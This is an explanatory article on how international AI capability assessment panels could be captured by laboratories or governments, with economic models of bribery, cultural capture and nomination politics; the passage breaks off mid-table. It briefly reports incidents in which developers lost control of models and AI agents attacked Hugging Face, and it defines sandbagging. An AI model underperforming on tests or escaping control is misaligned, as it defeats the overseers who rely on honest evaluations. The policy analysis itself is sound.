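# Capture of international AI capability assessment panels and safeguards on their composition

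## What do these panels do, and what counts as capturing one?

A capability assessment panel is a group of experts appointed by governments or an international organisation to judge what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and how dangerous that is. The systems that matter most here are the most capable models, which are trained by a handful of companies known as frontier developers or laboratories. Official panels of this kind are new. The United Nations and the European Union both seated theirs in 2026, and so far the members write reports and give advice. Some scientists and campaigners want much bigger decisions to depend on expert findings, up to an international halt in the training of new models. The companies and governments affected by such a finding would have a lot at stake, and any of them might try to influence it. Scholars of regulation use the term "capture" for lasting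 influence that shifts a public body's findings or procedures in favour of the interested party and against the public interest.

No international panel has yet ruled on a halt. The evidence on how such a panel might come under outside influence is therefore indirect. It comes from the short history of the AI panels and the longer record of bodies that assess climate, medicines or weapons, with inference where those records fall short.

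### The existing bodies

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in February 2026 from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they serve for three years in a personal capacity, disclose their conflicts of interest, and produce one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also write thematic briefs on subjects they choose. They synthesise and analyse existing research, and the resolution gives them no testing programme and no right to demand anything from a company.

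It also confines them to the non-military domain. This may restrict them more than it seems to, because skill at breaking into computer networks is a concern for banks and also of interest to armies. A government that wanted to exclude a finding could argue that the subject was military.

In its published answers to common questions, the United Nations describes the Panel as an early-warning system that will neither set nor enforce rules. It adds that the Panel's findings do not need UN approval. The members elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the intergovernmental meeting to which they report. Governments retain one form of control over the Panel, because the General Assembly may decide during its 82nd session, in 2027, whether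 and how the Panel's terms continue.

The International AI Safety Report, an older effort that Bengio also chairs, grew out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Around a hundred experts contribute to it, and some thirty governments and several international organisations nominated its advisory group. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report reviews the evidence but does not recommend policy.

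National institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute do most of the practical work of testing models. Their governments linked them in a network in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises, but the network issues no rulings. Some of the institutes test for capabilities on which a halt might one day depend. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) names the British institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among the government bodies that evaluate whether AI systems can do AI research on their own. The institutes' access to models depends on politics as well as on the goodwill of companies. In October 2026, the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving the British institute early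 access, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

### Qualified alerts in the European Union

The European Union's scientific panel comes closest to a trigger. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides for the panel to support the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models (models that can serve many different tasks). The Commission recruited 60 experts, most of whom work in universities, for renewable 24-month terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. The experts give advice and can also issue what the Act calls a qualified alert.

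To issue an alert under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel currently needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 51 covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models in this class have extra duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The EU therefore already has a legal category that experts can help to apply by judging what a model can do.

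The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Members may start work on an alert on their own initiative. More than half of all members must vote for it, or at least 31 if all 60 seats are full. The alert must contain reasons, the relevant facts and a point of contact at the company. It goes through a secure interface to the AI Office, which has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to either launch measures or close the alert. The Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies that information.

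If the Office goes ahead, the Commission can require documents from the developer, evaluate the model, or take the steps in the European Commission's *Article 93*. Under that article, it may request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed.

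The Office must answer an alert, but it does not have to do anything about the model. Somebody could therefore neutralise the panel by influencing the Office rather than the panel's 60 members. The Office can also limit what the panel learns. A request for a company's documents needs the backing of a third of the members, and the Office can still refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate.

It is also unclear how far an alert could lead to action while a model is still in training. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, see a gap in the rules for the research, testing and development phase. A Commission spokesman answered that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase on, where a loss of control affects the EU's internal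 market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an unnamed official gave a narrower account, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but will apply them once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. On either account, the hard case is the one for which people propose halts, a model still in training that looks dangerous to the experts but has not yet harmed anyone.

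The panel has so far used its softer powers. It held a special session on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, describes those questions and the planning of further work but mentions no qualified alert.

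### Capability triggers and proposed halts

A capability trigger is a level of AI capability that sets off an agreed consequence once a panel finds that a model has reached it. To work, it needs a description of the level, a test or other evidence, someone to judge that evidence, and the consequence itself. Public statements tend to describe the level and the consequence but leave out the evidence and who judges it.

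*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* reports a red line from a group of international scientists, under which no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. If a model wrote most of the code for its successor while engineers skimmed each change and clicked to accept it, a panel would have to decide whether the model had improved itself and whether the clicks counted as approval. Two honest panels might well decide differently. The looser the wording, the more the outcome depends on the people who interpret it, and the more an interested party gains by influencing them.

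Two published appeals show the main forms a halt could take. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines for AI, to be operating with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out that the signatories did not say what the lines should be, although many of them had also signed an earlier statement against autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model in tests). Enforcing any such line would have to begin with a finding that a model had crossed it, so expert judgement would trigger the halt, or whatever other penalty governments agreed on.

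The following month more than 1,000 people signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks humans at nearly every cognitive task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Under this plan, unlike the earlier appeal, the halt comes first and experts help to lift it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The signatories did not name a body that would establish whether the consensus existed. Both appeals are short public statements rather than draft treaties, and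 neither sets out a detailed role for a panel.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, made a more technical proposal in an open letter published on 13 October 2026, after that year's incidents. According to Tamindir's Turkish summary, *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı*, the letter asked organisations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt high-assurance containment at once. It asked governments to set up an international body, with specialists in AI and cybersecurity, to write standards for running internet-connected models safely. It also asked developers to report containment failures to that body and, in time, to the public. The signatories thought the safest approach in the near term was to cut such models off from outside networks altogether.

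According to published accounts of the letter, the signatories wanted a body that would set standards and keep a register of incidents. They did not ask for a halt in training, a capability level that would trigger one, or a panel to rule on such a level. But the standards would apply to "cyber-capable" models, so someone would have to decide which models qualify, and a developer that preferred laxer rules would have reason to care about that decision. The containment rule would therefore include a small capability trigger, though with a much milder consequence than a halt.

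### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes regulatory capture as a process in which industry co-opts a regulatory regime so that it puts private welfare above public welfare. The paper draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy in the United States, and it separates the outcomes that would amount to capture from the channels through which industry pursues them. The outcomes that worried the experts most were an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting was the most common channel, raised in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by advocacy (13), academic capture (10), the management of information (9), and influence through status and through the media (7 each). These counts reflect what the experts suspect and do not measure how often each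 channel works.

The separation is worth keeping for panels, with two changes. Governments belong among the interested parties, since a state can sway an international panel as easily as a company can. The outcome also needs a different description, because an assessment panel does not regulate and so cannot regulate weakly. The public wants an accurate answer from it, reached by procedures declared in advance. Capture of a panel then requires both a finding or procedure that departs from what the evidence supports, to the benefit of an interested party, and a mechanism by which that party caused the departure. This definition also avoids the question of whether a halt would be good for the world, on which even people with no stake disagree.

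A hypothetical agreement illustrates why both parts are necessary. The training of larger models would stop worldwide once a 20-member panel found that some model could break into a well-defended power grid without human help.

In the first version, a laboratory lends the panel the engineers who build its practice grid. Over two years, these engineers steer the exercises toward tasks that their employer's model does poorly. The panel reports that no model has reached the level, although one has. This counts as capture because the finding is wrong, the laboratory benefits from it, and the laboratory's engineers brought it about.

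In the second version, the panel's own staff build the practice grid and forget to give the model a common piece of software that any real attacker would use. The panel reaches the same wrong finding and the laboratory profits just as much, but this is an honest error because the laboratory did nothing to cause it.

Now suppose that governments meet in open session and raise the level, so that a model must break into three grids before training stops. Laboratories argue for the change under their own names. The new rule may be foolish, but it was negotiated openly by governments with the authority to change the trigger, and the panel still makes its own judgement of what a model can do.

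Finally, 11 members hold that success on a practice grid proves the ability, while 9 object that real grids differ too much from it. This is ordinary disagreement among experts, because both groups publish their reasons and nobody gains from either answer.

The first two versions look identical from outside until somebody asks who built the practice grid. A model's true capability may come to light only years later, if at all, so an investigator will usually find evidence of a mechanism well before evidence of a wrong result. The mechanism alone does not prove that the result was wrong. A member whose travel was paid for by a laboratory has a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could sway their judgement, but may still vote as the evidence requires.

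Experts can disagree about AI capabilities without any panel having been captured. CNA notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The signatories partly agreed with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better sandboxes could have prevented. Bengio signed the letter while he co-chaired the UN Panel and sat on the EU's. A member who publicly argues a position under his own name has not captured the panel, though a laboratory that disliked a later finding would probably bring it up.

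### Toward silence or toward alarm

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were thinking mainly of companies that want less oversight. But when a capability threshold triggers action, interested parties could gain from a false finding that a model hasn't crossed it or from a false finding that one has. Nobody has yet shown that either has happened on an AI panel, so what follows is reasoning about motives.

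The leading laboratory has the clearest reason to hide a crossing, because a halt would stop its next product. The government of the country where it is based may also want to hide it, for the sake of tax revenue, national prestige or military use. A laboratory that is a year behind has the opposite interest, because a halt would hurt it less than it would hurt the leader and would give it time to win customers and improve its engineering. The same is true of a state whose industry is behind. Even the leader might welcome a false alarm at times, such as just after it has released a new model, because a halt would stop rivals from training one to match it. The finding a party prefers can therefore change within months, and a rule that keeps one kind of interest off the panel, such as a ban on laboratory employees, does not keep out the others.

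A panel's voting rule affects whether it is easier to make the panel understate danger or overstate it. An alert from the EU panel requires a majority of its members, so an absence counts the same as a no vote. (The panel's rules of procedure may allow decisions by silence, in which a member who raises no objection counts as agreeing, and that would change the calculation.) With 60 seats, a party that wants no alert needs 30 members to be too doubtful, cautious or busy to support one. A party that wants a false alert has to get 31 members to put reasons in writing, which the AI Office will then check. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 would reverse this, because the halt would already be in force and a party that wanted to prolong it would only have to keep enough scientists unconvinced to prevent consensus. In both cases the easier tactic is to spread doubt, which would hide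 danger under the EU's rule and exaggerate it under the statement's.

A false alarm would probably also come to light sooner than a finding that hides a crossed threshold. A false alarm stops work at once and gives every developer a reason to demand the evidence. When a crossing is hidden, work continues, and those with the most money at stake don't want to see the evidence.

### Forums that seat company heads openly

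Some international bodies on AI include company leaders by design, and the definition of capture does not fit them well. The AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva on 8 July 2026, is co-chaired by Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. It has more than 40 founding members, according to Salesforce's announcement, *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026). A critical report by Common Dreams lists the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft, and co-founders of the laboratories Anthropic and Cohere among them. Benioff named AI infrastructure, uses in health and education, and trust and safety as subjects for the first meeting. *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission* (Carey, 2026) notes that the Commission has priorities but no binding mandate.

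The list of members makes it clear that these executives have interests in AI policy. They do not claim to speak as disinterested experts, and the Commission makes no findings on what a model can do. If it recommends more data centres, readers can discount the advice. It would be different if the same executives sat on the UN Panel, because governments are meant to treat what the Panel says as the view of independent scientists. The EU makes this distinction in its own system by giving industry a voice in a separate Advisory Forum.

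The two UN-linked bodies could still become hard to separate. Both carry the UN's name, and the Panel published its preliminary report on the day that Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) broke the news of the Commission. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, writes in its *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* that the Commission's work will complement the Panel's. The ITU provides the Commission's secretariat, the staff who organise its work, and contributes staff to the Panel's secretariat, so one agency now serves both the company heads and the experts who assess what their companies build. The United Nations insists that the ITU staff do not direct the Panel's science, and no evidence suggests otherwise.

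## Why would experts give way to those they assess?

The members of an assessment panel, unlike the executives on the AI for Good Commission, should speak only for themselves. Theories of capture offer different reasons why they might serve an interested party anyway, including money, friendship, admiration and exhaustion. The theories mostly concern American railways, utilities and banks, so applying them to a small scientific panel requires inference, and some fit it much better than others.

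### Small groups with a lot to lose

The economic theory of capture goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. In Stigler's account, an industry wants things that only a state can provide, such as subsidies, price controls and barriers against new competitors, and political parties supply them in return for votes and resources. The voters who bear the cost rarely object, because each loses too little to make it worth finding out. His example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year and which he thought they would have rejected in a direct and informed vote.

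He drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that the public's scattered interests do not motivate people enough to compete with an industry's narrow interest. The smaller the group, the more each member stands to gain or lose, and the more willing each is to pay for influence. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the same reasoning to technology law and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

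A halt in training would produce an extreme version of this imbalance. Suppose a true finding would cost one laboratory $500 million and spare the world's eight billion people $2 billion in harm. The public would gain four times what the laboratory loses, but only 25 cents per person. The laboratory will hire people to contest the finding, while hardly anyone will spend time defending it.

Panel members do not stand for election, so a laboratory cannot influence them by offering votes or campaign money. The politicians who appoint the panel, fund it and decide what its findings trigger do need both. On Stigler's account, one would therefore look for capture first among governments, when they write the trigger. He also proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to keep newcomers out, so established laboratories might press for a trigger that stops new training runs but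 leaves their existing models on sale.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s each American state set its own weight limits for trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms had many of them, where railway hauls were too long for trucks to be much of a threat, and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. In a second test, on when states began to license various occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler admitted that the results were not robust. Both tests concern rules made by states, and neither shows an expert changing a technical judgement. An essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center,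 lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the "as a rule" sentence as the prime example.

Stigler thought it useless to preach to regulators who favoured the railways. He argued that reformers would have to change the political support for the regulators and reward them for things unrelated to their services to the industry. He did not say how large the rewards would have to be.

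### What silence is worth

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) offers an answer using a model with three parties: a monopoly, an agency that oversees it, and a Congress that relies on the agency's reports to decide how much to pay the firm. The firm knows whether its costs are naturally low or high. The agency sometimes finds out, and then it has proof that it can show to Congress. It can hide the proof and claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof. A low-cost firm earns more when Congress doesn't know its costs are low, so it is willing to pay the agency to stay silent.

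Some capability findings are also easier to suppress than to fake. If a tester watches a model break into a well-defended network, the log of the attack proves that the model can do it. Someone who wants to suppress the result can lose the log or stop testing early, but inventing a convincing log for a model that lacks the skill would be much harder.

In a simplified version of the model, a single expert sees that a threshold has been crossed. If the expert reports it, the firm loses S. Passing benefits to the expert is wasteful, because a bribe risks prosecution and a favour such as a lavish dinner is worth less to the guest than it costs the host. Laffont and Tirole call this waste λ (lambda), so each dollar of benefit to the expert costs the firm 1+λ dollars. The firm will spend up to S on the expert's silence, so the expert can receive at most S/(1+λ). To keep the expert honest, the reward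 for reporting must be at least that large.

With invented figures of S = $500 million and λ = 1.5, each dollar of benefit costs the firm $2.50, and the reward for honesty has to be $200 million. No stipend comes close to that, and raising the members' pay from $20,000 to $100,000 a year would barely change the firm's calculation.

A huge bonus for reporting a crossing would do harm in any case. It works in the original model because the agency cannot forge evidence, but much of a panel's evidence is more open to interpretation than a log. For example, experts must judge whether a practice network resembles a real one, and an expert who stood to earn $200 million by saying yes would have a strong incentive to do so.

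Laffont and Tirole first propose lowering the stake. In their model, Congress does this by giving high-cost firms weaker incentives to save money, which reduces what a low-cost firm gains by hiding that its costs are low. Governments could lower the stake in a capability finding by giving it a milder consequence, such as a 30-day pause while a second team repeats the tests. If the pause cost the firm $50 million, the most it could deliver to the expert would drop to $20 million. But a milder consequence may protect the public less, and if the second team's finding leads to a full halt, the firm will try to influence that team instead.

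In the model's solution, nobody pays a bribe because Congress has made bribery unprofitable. Society still loses, since Congress has to pay for honesty and accept higher costs. Similarly, a panel with no record of misconduct may have achieved this by using slow procedures and turning away good candidates.

The remaining protections make transfers between firm and expert less efficient. Disclosure rules, bans on gifts and limits on later employment all raise λ. So does choosing scrupulous people, because Laffont and Tirole count an official's sense of public service among the things that make transfers inefficient. If raising λ were the only defence, though, it would have to reach about 10,000 to bring the required reward down to $50,000 with the same S.

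A panel can also force the firm to win over more people. The table below divides the same $200 million by the number of members the firm needs to silence on a 20-person panel. It assumes that each member the firm approaches has an independent 20 percent chance of exposing the offer, which is again an invented figure.

| How the panel handles a crossing | Members the firm must win over | Most it could deliver to each | Chance that nobody exposes it |
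|---|---|---|---|
| One member runs the tests and sees the results alone | 1 | $200 million | 80% |
| All members see the results, and a report needs 11 votes | 10 | $20 million | 11% |
| All members see the results, and any of them may publish the evidence | 20 | $10 million | 1% |

Even in the last row, each member could receive more than most scientists earn in a lifetime. Larger numbers therefore protect the panel mainly by raising the risk of exposure, and hardly at all by raising the price. The percentages are also optimistic, because a firm would start with the members it thought least likely to talk, and members who answer to the same employer or government do not decide independently. If any member can publish, one who is mistaken or has a stake in the outcome could raise a false alarm, although the others could check the published evidence.

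Exposure deters the firm only if it costs more than the halt the firm was trying to avoid. Suppose the deal comes to light with probability d, and the firm then suffers both the halt and a penalty P. If avoiding the halt saves the firm S, hiding the crossing is worth (1 − d)S − dP before the firm pays anyone. With no penalty, this is positive unless exposure is certain, so the firm still has a reason to try. With a penalty of $2 billion, it falls to zero once the chance of exposure reaches 20 percent. A panel that only writes reports cannot impose such a penalty, so governments would have to.

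In the model, groups that gain from the truth also have no corrupting influence, because the agency would report the truth anyway. Groups that gain from ignorance have a lot of influence, and their efforts can add up. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a factory that wants to hide its low costs and neighbours who want it to produce less because it pollutes. Both are better off if Congress knows nothing, which makes them "objective accomplices". A laboratory and its home government could reinforce each other in the same way. A rival that hopes for a halt has no reason to corrupt the panel when the crossing is real, since it only needs the panel to do its job. The greater danger when the evidence is hard is therefore that the panel stays silent about a real crossing, though the rival could also gain from corrupting the panel if the evidence is soft.

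In a companion paper, Laffont and Tirole (1988) consider public hearings, at which advocacy groups can challenge a regulator that has sided with the industry. A panel could give outsiders a similar chance to challenge it by publishing its draft evidence for comment, though many commenters would have interests of their own.

The largest omission here is the role of governments. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, which they call an oversimplification. On an international panel, a group of governments takes the place of Congress, and some of them are home to the laboratories. A government that wants a member to stay silent can refuse to reappoint them, or let their university know that a grant is in doubt. No benefit changes hands, so λ is irrelevant, and a threat that works never has to be carried out. Companies can also make threats, such as a lawsuit or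 a public attack on a member's competence. Laffont and Tirole touch on a milder version of this when they list an industry's restraint in criticising an agency among its means of influence.

### Influence without payment

The legal scholar James Kwak (2013) argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that American regulators went along with the banks before the 2008 financial crisis partly out of self-interest, but also because the industry convinced them that deregulation was good for the public. He called this influence through shared identity, status and social ties "cultural capture". ProMarket quotes him as saying that regulators more readily adopt positions from people they see as members of their own group or as their superiors in status, and that social relationships have a similar effect. Engstrom (2013) describes the process as a "creeping colonization of ideas", by which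 an industry gets its regulators to think as it does.

The idea fits a panel of AI scientists fairly well. Many of the people able to judge a frontier model probably trained alongside the people who build them, and they go to the same conferences. A member might hear from a former student, now at a laboratory, that a test was unfair because the testers had given the model hints. The objection may be sound, but she may give it more weight than she would give a stranger's, and her colleagues may do the same with their own former students. The panel's errors would then all lean the same way, and adding members with the same background would not cancel them out. Safeguards against bribery do not help, because there is no offer to expose. Shared culture can also push a panel toward alarm if its members come from circles where worry about AI is seen as a sign of seriousness.

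In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded to critics that cultural capture is hard to prove, because a regulatory decision always has more than enough causes and data on social ties, such as whose children go to school together, are hard to find. Later researchers have not agreed on what to look for. The systematic review *Cultural capture among regulators* found seven descriptions of the phenomenon and ten mechanisms in 39 studies. It reduced these to five concepts (closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks) and a single definition, which centres on social and psychological processes that bias what regulators believe and do.

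A panel could test itself for one form of capture, deference to a laboratory's status. It could give half its members a set of results with the laboratory's name attached and the other half the same results without it. If the members who saw the name judged a prestigious laboratory's model more favourably, the panel would have some evidence that status was affecting its judgement.

Experts may also give way because they are tired. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how American agencies write rules and found that Congress and the courts had failed to require any filter on what participants submit, while the incentives encouraged everyone to provide too much information rather than too little. In what she calls information capture, an interested party can gain control of a decision by overwhelming the people who make it with information.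 It can do so lawfully, with accurate documents, while appearing generous.

Part-time experts are easily overloaded with information. Suppose that a laboratory sends the panel 4,000 pages of test records. A member who reads 30 pages an hour and has one eight-hour day a week for the work will need nearly 17 weeks to finish them. The panel will more likely read a summary, which gives whoever wrote it considerable influence over the finding. Members who have not finished the material will tend to withhold their votes, which counts against an alert under the EU panel's majority rule. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on how AI regulators can acquire technical knowledge, von Knebel also counts the opposite tactic, sharing only the evidence that suits the company, as information capture. Laboratories are well placed to do that because they control access to the models.

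### How much proof an accusation needs

This kind of influence is easy to suspect and hard to rule out, so capture is a tempting charge against any finding one dislikes. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who edited the book containing Kwak's chapter, want accusers to prove capture rather than presume it. Under their test, an accuser must set out what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and plausibly caused this shift.

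Intent is the hardest element of cultural capture to establish. If panel members admire a laboratory's scientists and the laboratory has done nothing to encourage it, a finding that errs in the laboratory's favour is biased, but Carpenter and Moss would not call the panel captured. The risk to the public is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because penalising the laboratory would achieve nothing, while a more varied membership might help.

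Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. In von Knebel's summary, strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, while weak capture merely produces much worse results than were possible. A panel that recognised real crossings six months late under pressure from a laboratory would be weakly captured, but still worth having. A panel would be strongly captured if it cleared every model and governments closed their own testing programmes because they trusted it, since the public would have been better off without the panel.

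### Evidence from AI policy

The two main studies of industry influence on AI policy fall short of this standard, and neither is about scientific panels. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. They chose interviewees for their expertise, partly through referrals from people they knew, and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. In each interview they showed a table of ways industry exerts influence and asked what was missing and which mattered most. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently, using a final list of 15 mechanisms. The table probably prompted interviewees to mention the mechanisms on it, which may partly explain the high counts for some of them.

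Most interviewees did not think that capture had already occurred in American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about the level of industry influence. The listed mechanism most relevant to panels is what Wei and colleagues call private regulator capture, in which companies influence the auditors or standards bodies that do part of a regulator's work. Only one interviewee, an employee of a European think tank, raised procedural obstruction, suggesting that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. One person's suspicion is weak evidence, but it concerns committees of experts, and delay would benefit any party that needed a panel's report to come out after its next model.

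In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture drawn from research and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the evasion or contentious interpretation of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

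A count like this depends on what journalists cover, and they tend to write about lobbying when a law or a summit is in the news. It cannot show how often influence succeeds. Birhane and colleagues also use a broader notion of capture than Carpenter and Moss do, one that can include a company repeating a slogan about red tape even if no policy changes.

Only some of what both studies describe would apply to a panel. Lobbying legislators matters less to a body that passes no laws, and a panel has no copyright rules for a company to evade. Agenda-setting applies more easily, because whoever persuades a panel to test for one danger also takes up time it could have spent on another. Retaliation against researchers, which Birhane and colleagues report among the industry's methods, also applies more easily. A scientist who has seen a colleague suffer for criticising a laboratory may soften her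 own findings even if the company never contacts her.

The one case involving an actual panel of AI experts is the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". According to von Knebel, the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". The case shows how a panel's membership can affect what it is willing to write. But the group was drafting ethical guidelines, on which people with different values will disagree, and its industry members sat openly as industry representatives. An assessment panel has to decide whether a model can do something, and a majority that preferred a positive vision would find it harder to deny a successful attack than to drop a red line.

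### Bootleggers and Baptists

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that industry would obtain weak rules. A rival argument is that industry may want strict rules and get them with the help of people who sincerely fear AI. It is based on the economist Bruce Yandle's account of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not need to conspire, and the Baptists made the laws respectable, which the bootleggers could not have done.

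The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. Five or six companies have traded the lead in AI, with another ten close behind, and prices, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Companies under this much pressure might welcome rules whose costs fall mainly on smaller rivals. The institute accepts that many advocates are sincere but thinks the outcome is the same as if the companies had lobbied for the rules themselves.

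On a panel, the argument would apply to members who hold strong views about the danger of AI and have no financial ties. A declaration of interests would reveal nothing about them. A laboratory that stood to gain from a halt could help these members by supplying evidence of danger and publicly praising their courage. The laboratory would then get its halt from members who were reporting what they believed.

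The evidence that this happens in AI is weak. The R Street Institute shows that companies have a motive, but it does not identify a rule that came about this way. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that already keeps newcomers out. Another said developers were not seeking such barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products, but this reason is weaker in the competitive market the institute describes.

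Even a proven alliance would not make a finding false, though it would be a good reason for someone else to repeat the test. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies that complain of capture when it suits them. A laboratory facing a halt could call the panel's most worried members Baptists and avoid discussing the test results.

The R Street Institute would rather leave the assessment of AI models to private organisations that compete for business. It argues that an assessor that vouched for unsafe models would lose its credibility and then its customers, and it believes the market disciplines insurers and credit-rating agencies in the same way. Von Knebel, however, uses credit-rating agencies as an example of capture. He writes that they lobbied the American financial regulator for a system of official recognition that kept competitors out, and that the resulting oligopoly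 contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Even if the fault lay in official recognition rather than the market, as a defender of private assessment could argue, governments would have to decide whose ratings counted once a private rating could stop a company from training its next model. AI assessors would then have the same reason to lobby for recognition that the credit-rating agencies had.

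## How do governments influence who sits on a panel?

Private assessors would need governments to recognise them, but an international panel depends on governments even more because they write its rules and fill its seats. Governments can influence its membership through nominations, shortlisting, voting, and the choice of chair and secretariat. They can later dismiss members or decline to renew their terms. The UN Panel is still in its first term, so most of the evidence on the later stages comes from older bodies.

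### Who may nominate

Member states negotiated for eight months over how to choose the UN Panel. Developing countries, which negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77 (G77) and usually speak together with China, wanted a large role for governments. In their February 2025 *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, they asked for a structure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Governments would sit in a plenary and elect the panel's leadership, called a bureau, and independent scientists would do the work below them.

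In the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), Costa Rica and Spain, whose ambassadors led the talks, proposed an open nomination process overseen by a selection committee. Two weeks later the G77 "strongly" rejected the committee, arguing that it would be unnecessary if states elected the panel's leaders and scientists were chosen using published criteria.

Oweke represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that governments accept the authority of institutions that reflect their circumstances and respond to their priorities, and that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments risk writing reports that no policymaker uses. The richer countries, by contrast, "fervently opposed" any channel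 for government influence, because a panel that answers to governments may lose its scientific credibility. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, later gave the General Assembly another reason the question mattered so much to poorer countries. She said the Global South knows what it is to depend on systems it did not build and cannot inspect, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

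The arguments for and against letting governments nominate experts would both be stronger if a panel's finding could stop a training run. Governments would find it easier to defy experts they had no part in choosing, but those with a laboratory to protect would also have more reason to nominate sympathetic experts.

The drafts went back and forth between the two positions. The table shows who had the power to choose panel members, from the first draft to the text the Assembly adopted.

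| Draft, 2025 | Who would choose the members | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts | Elect 40 advisers |
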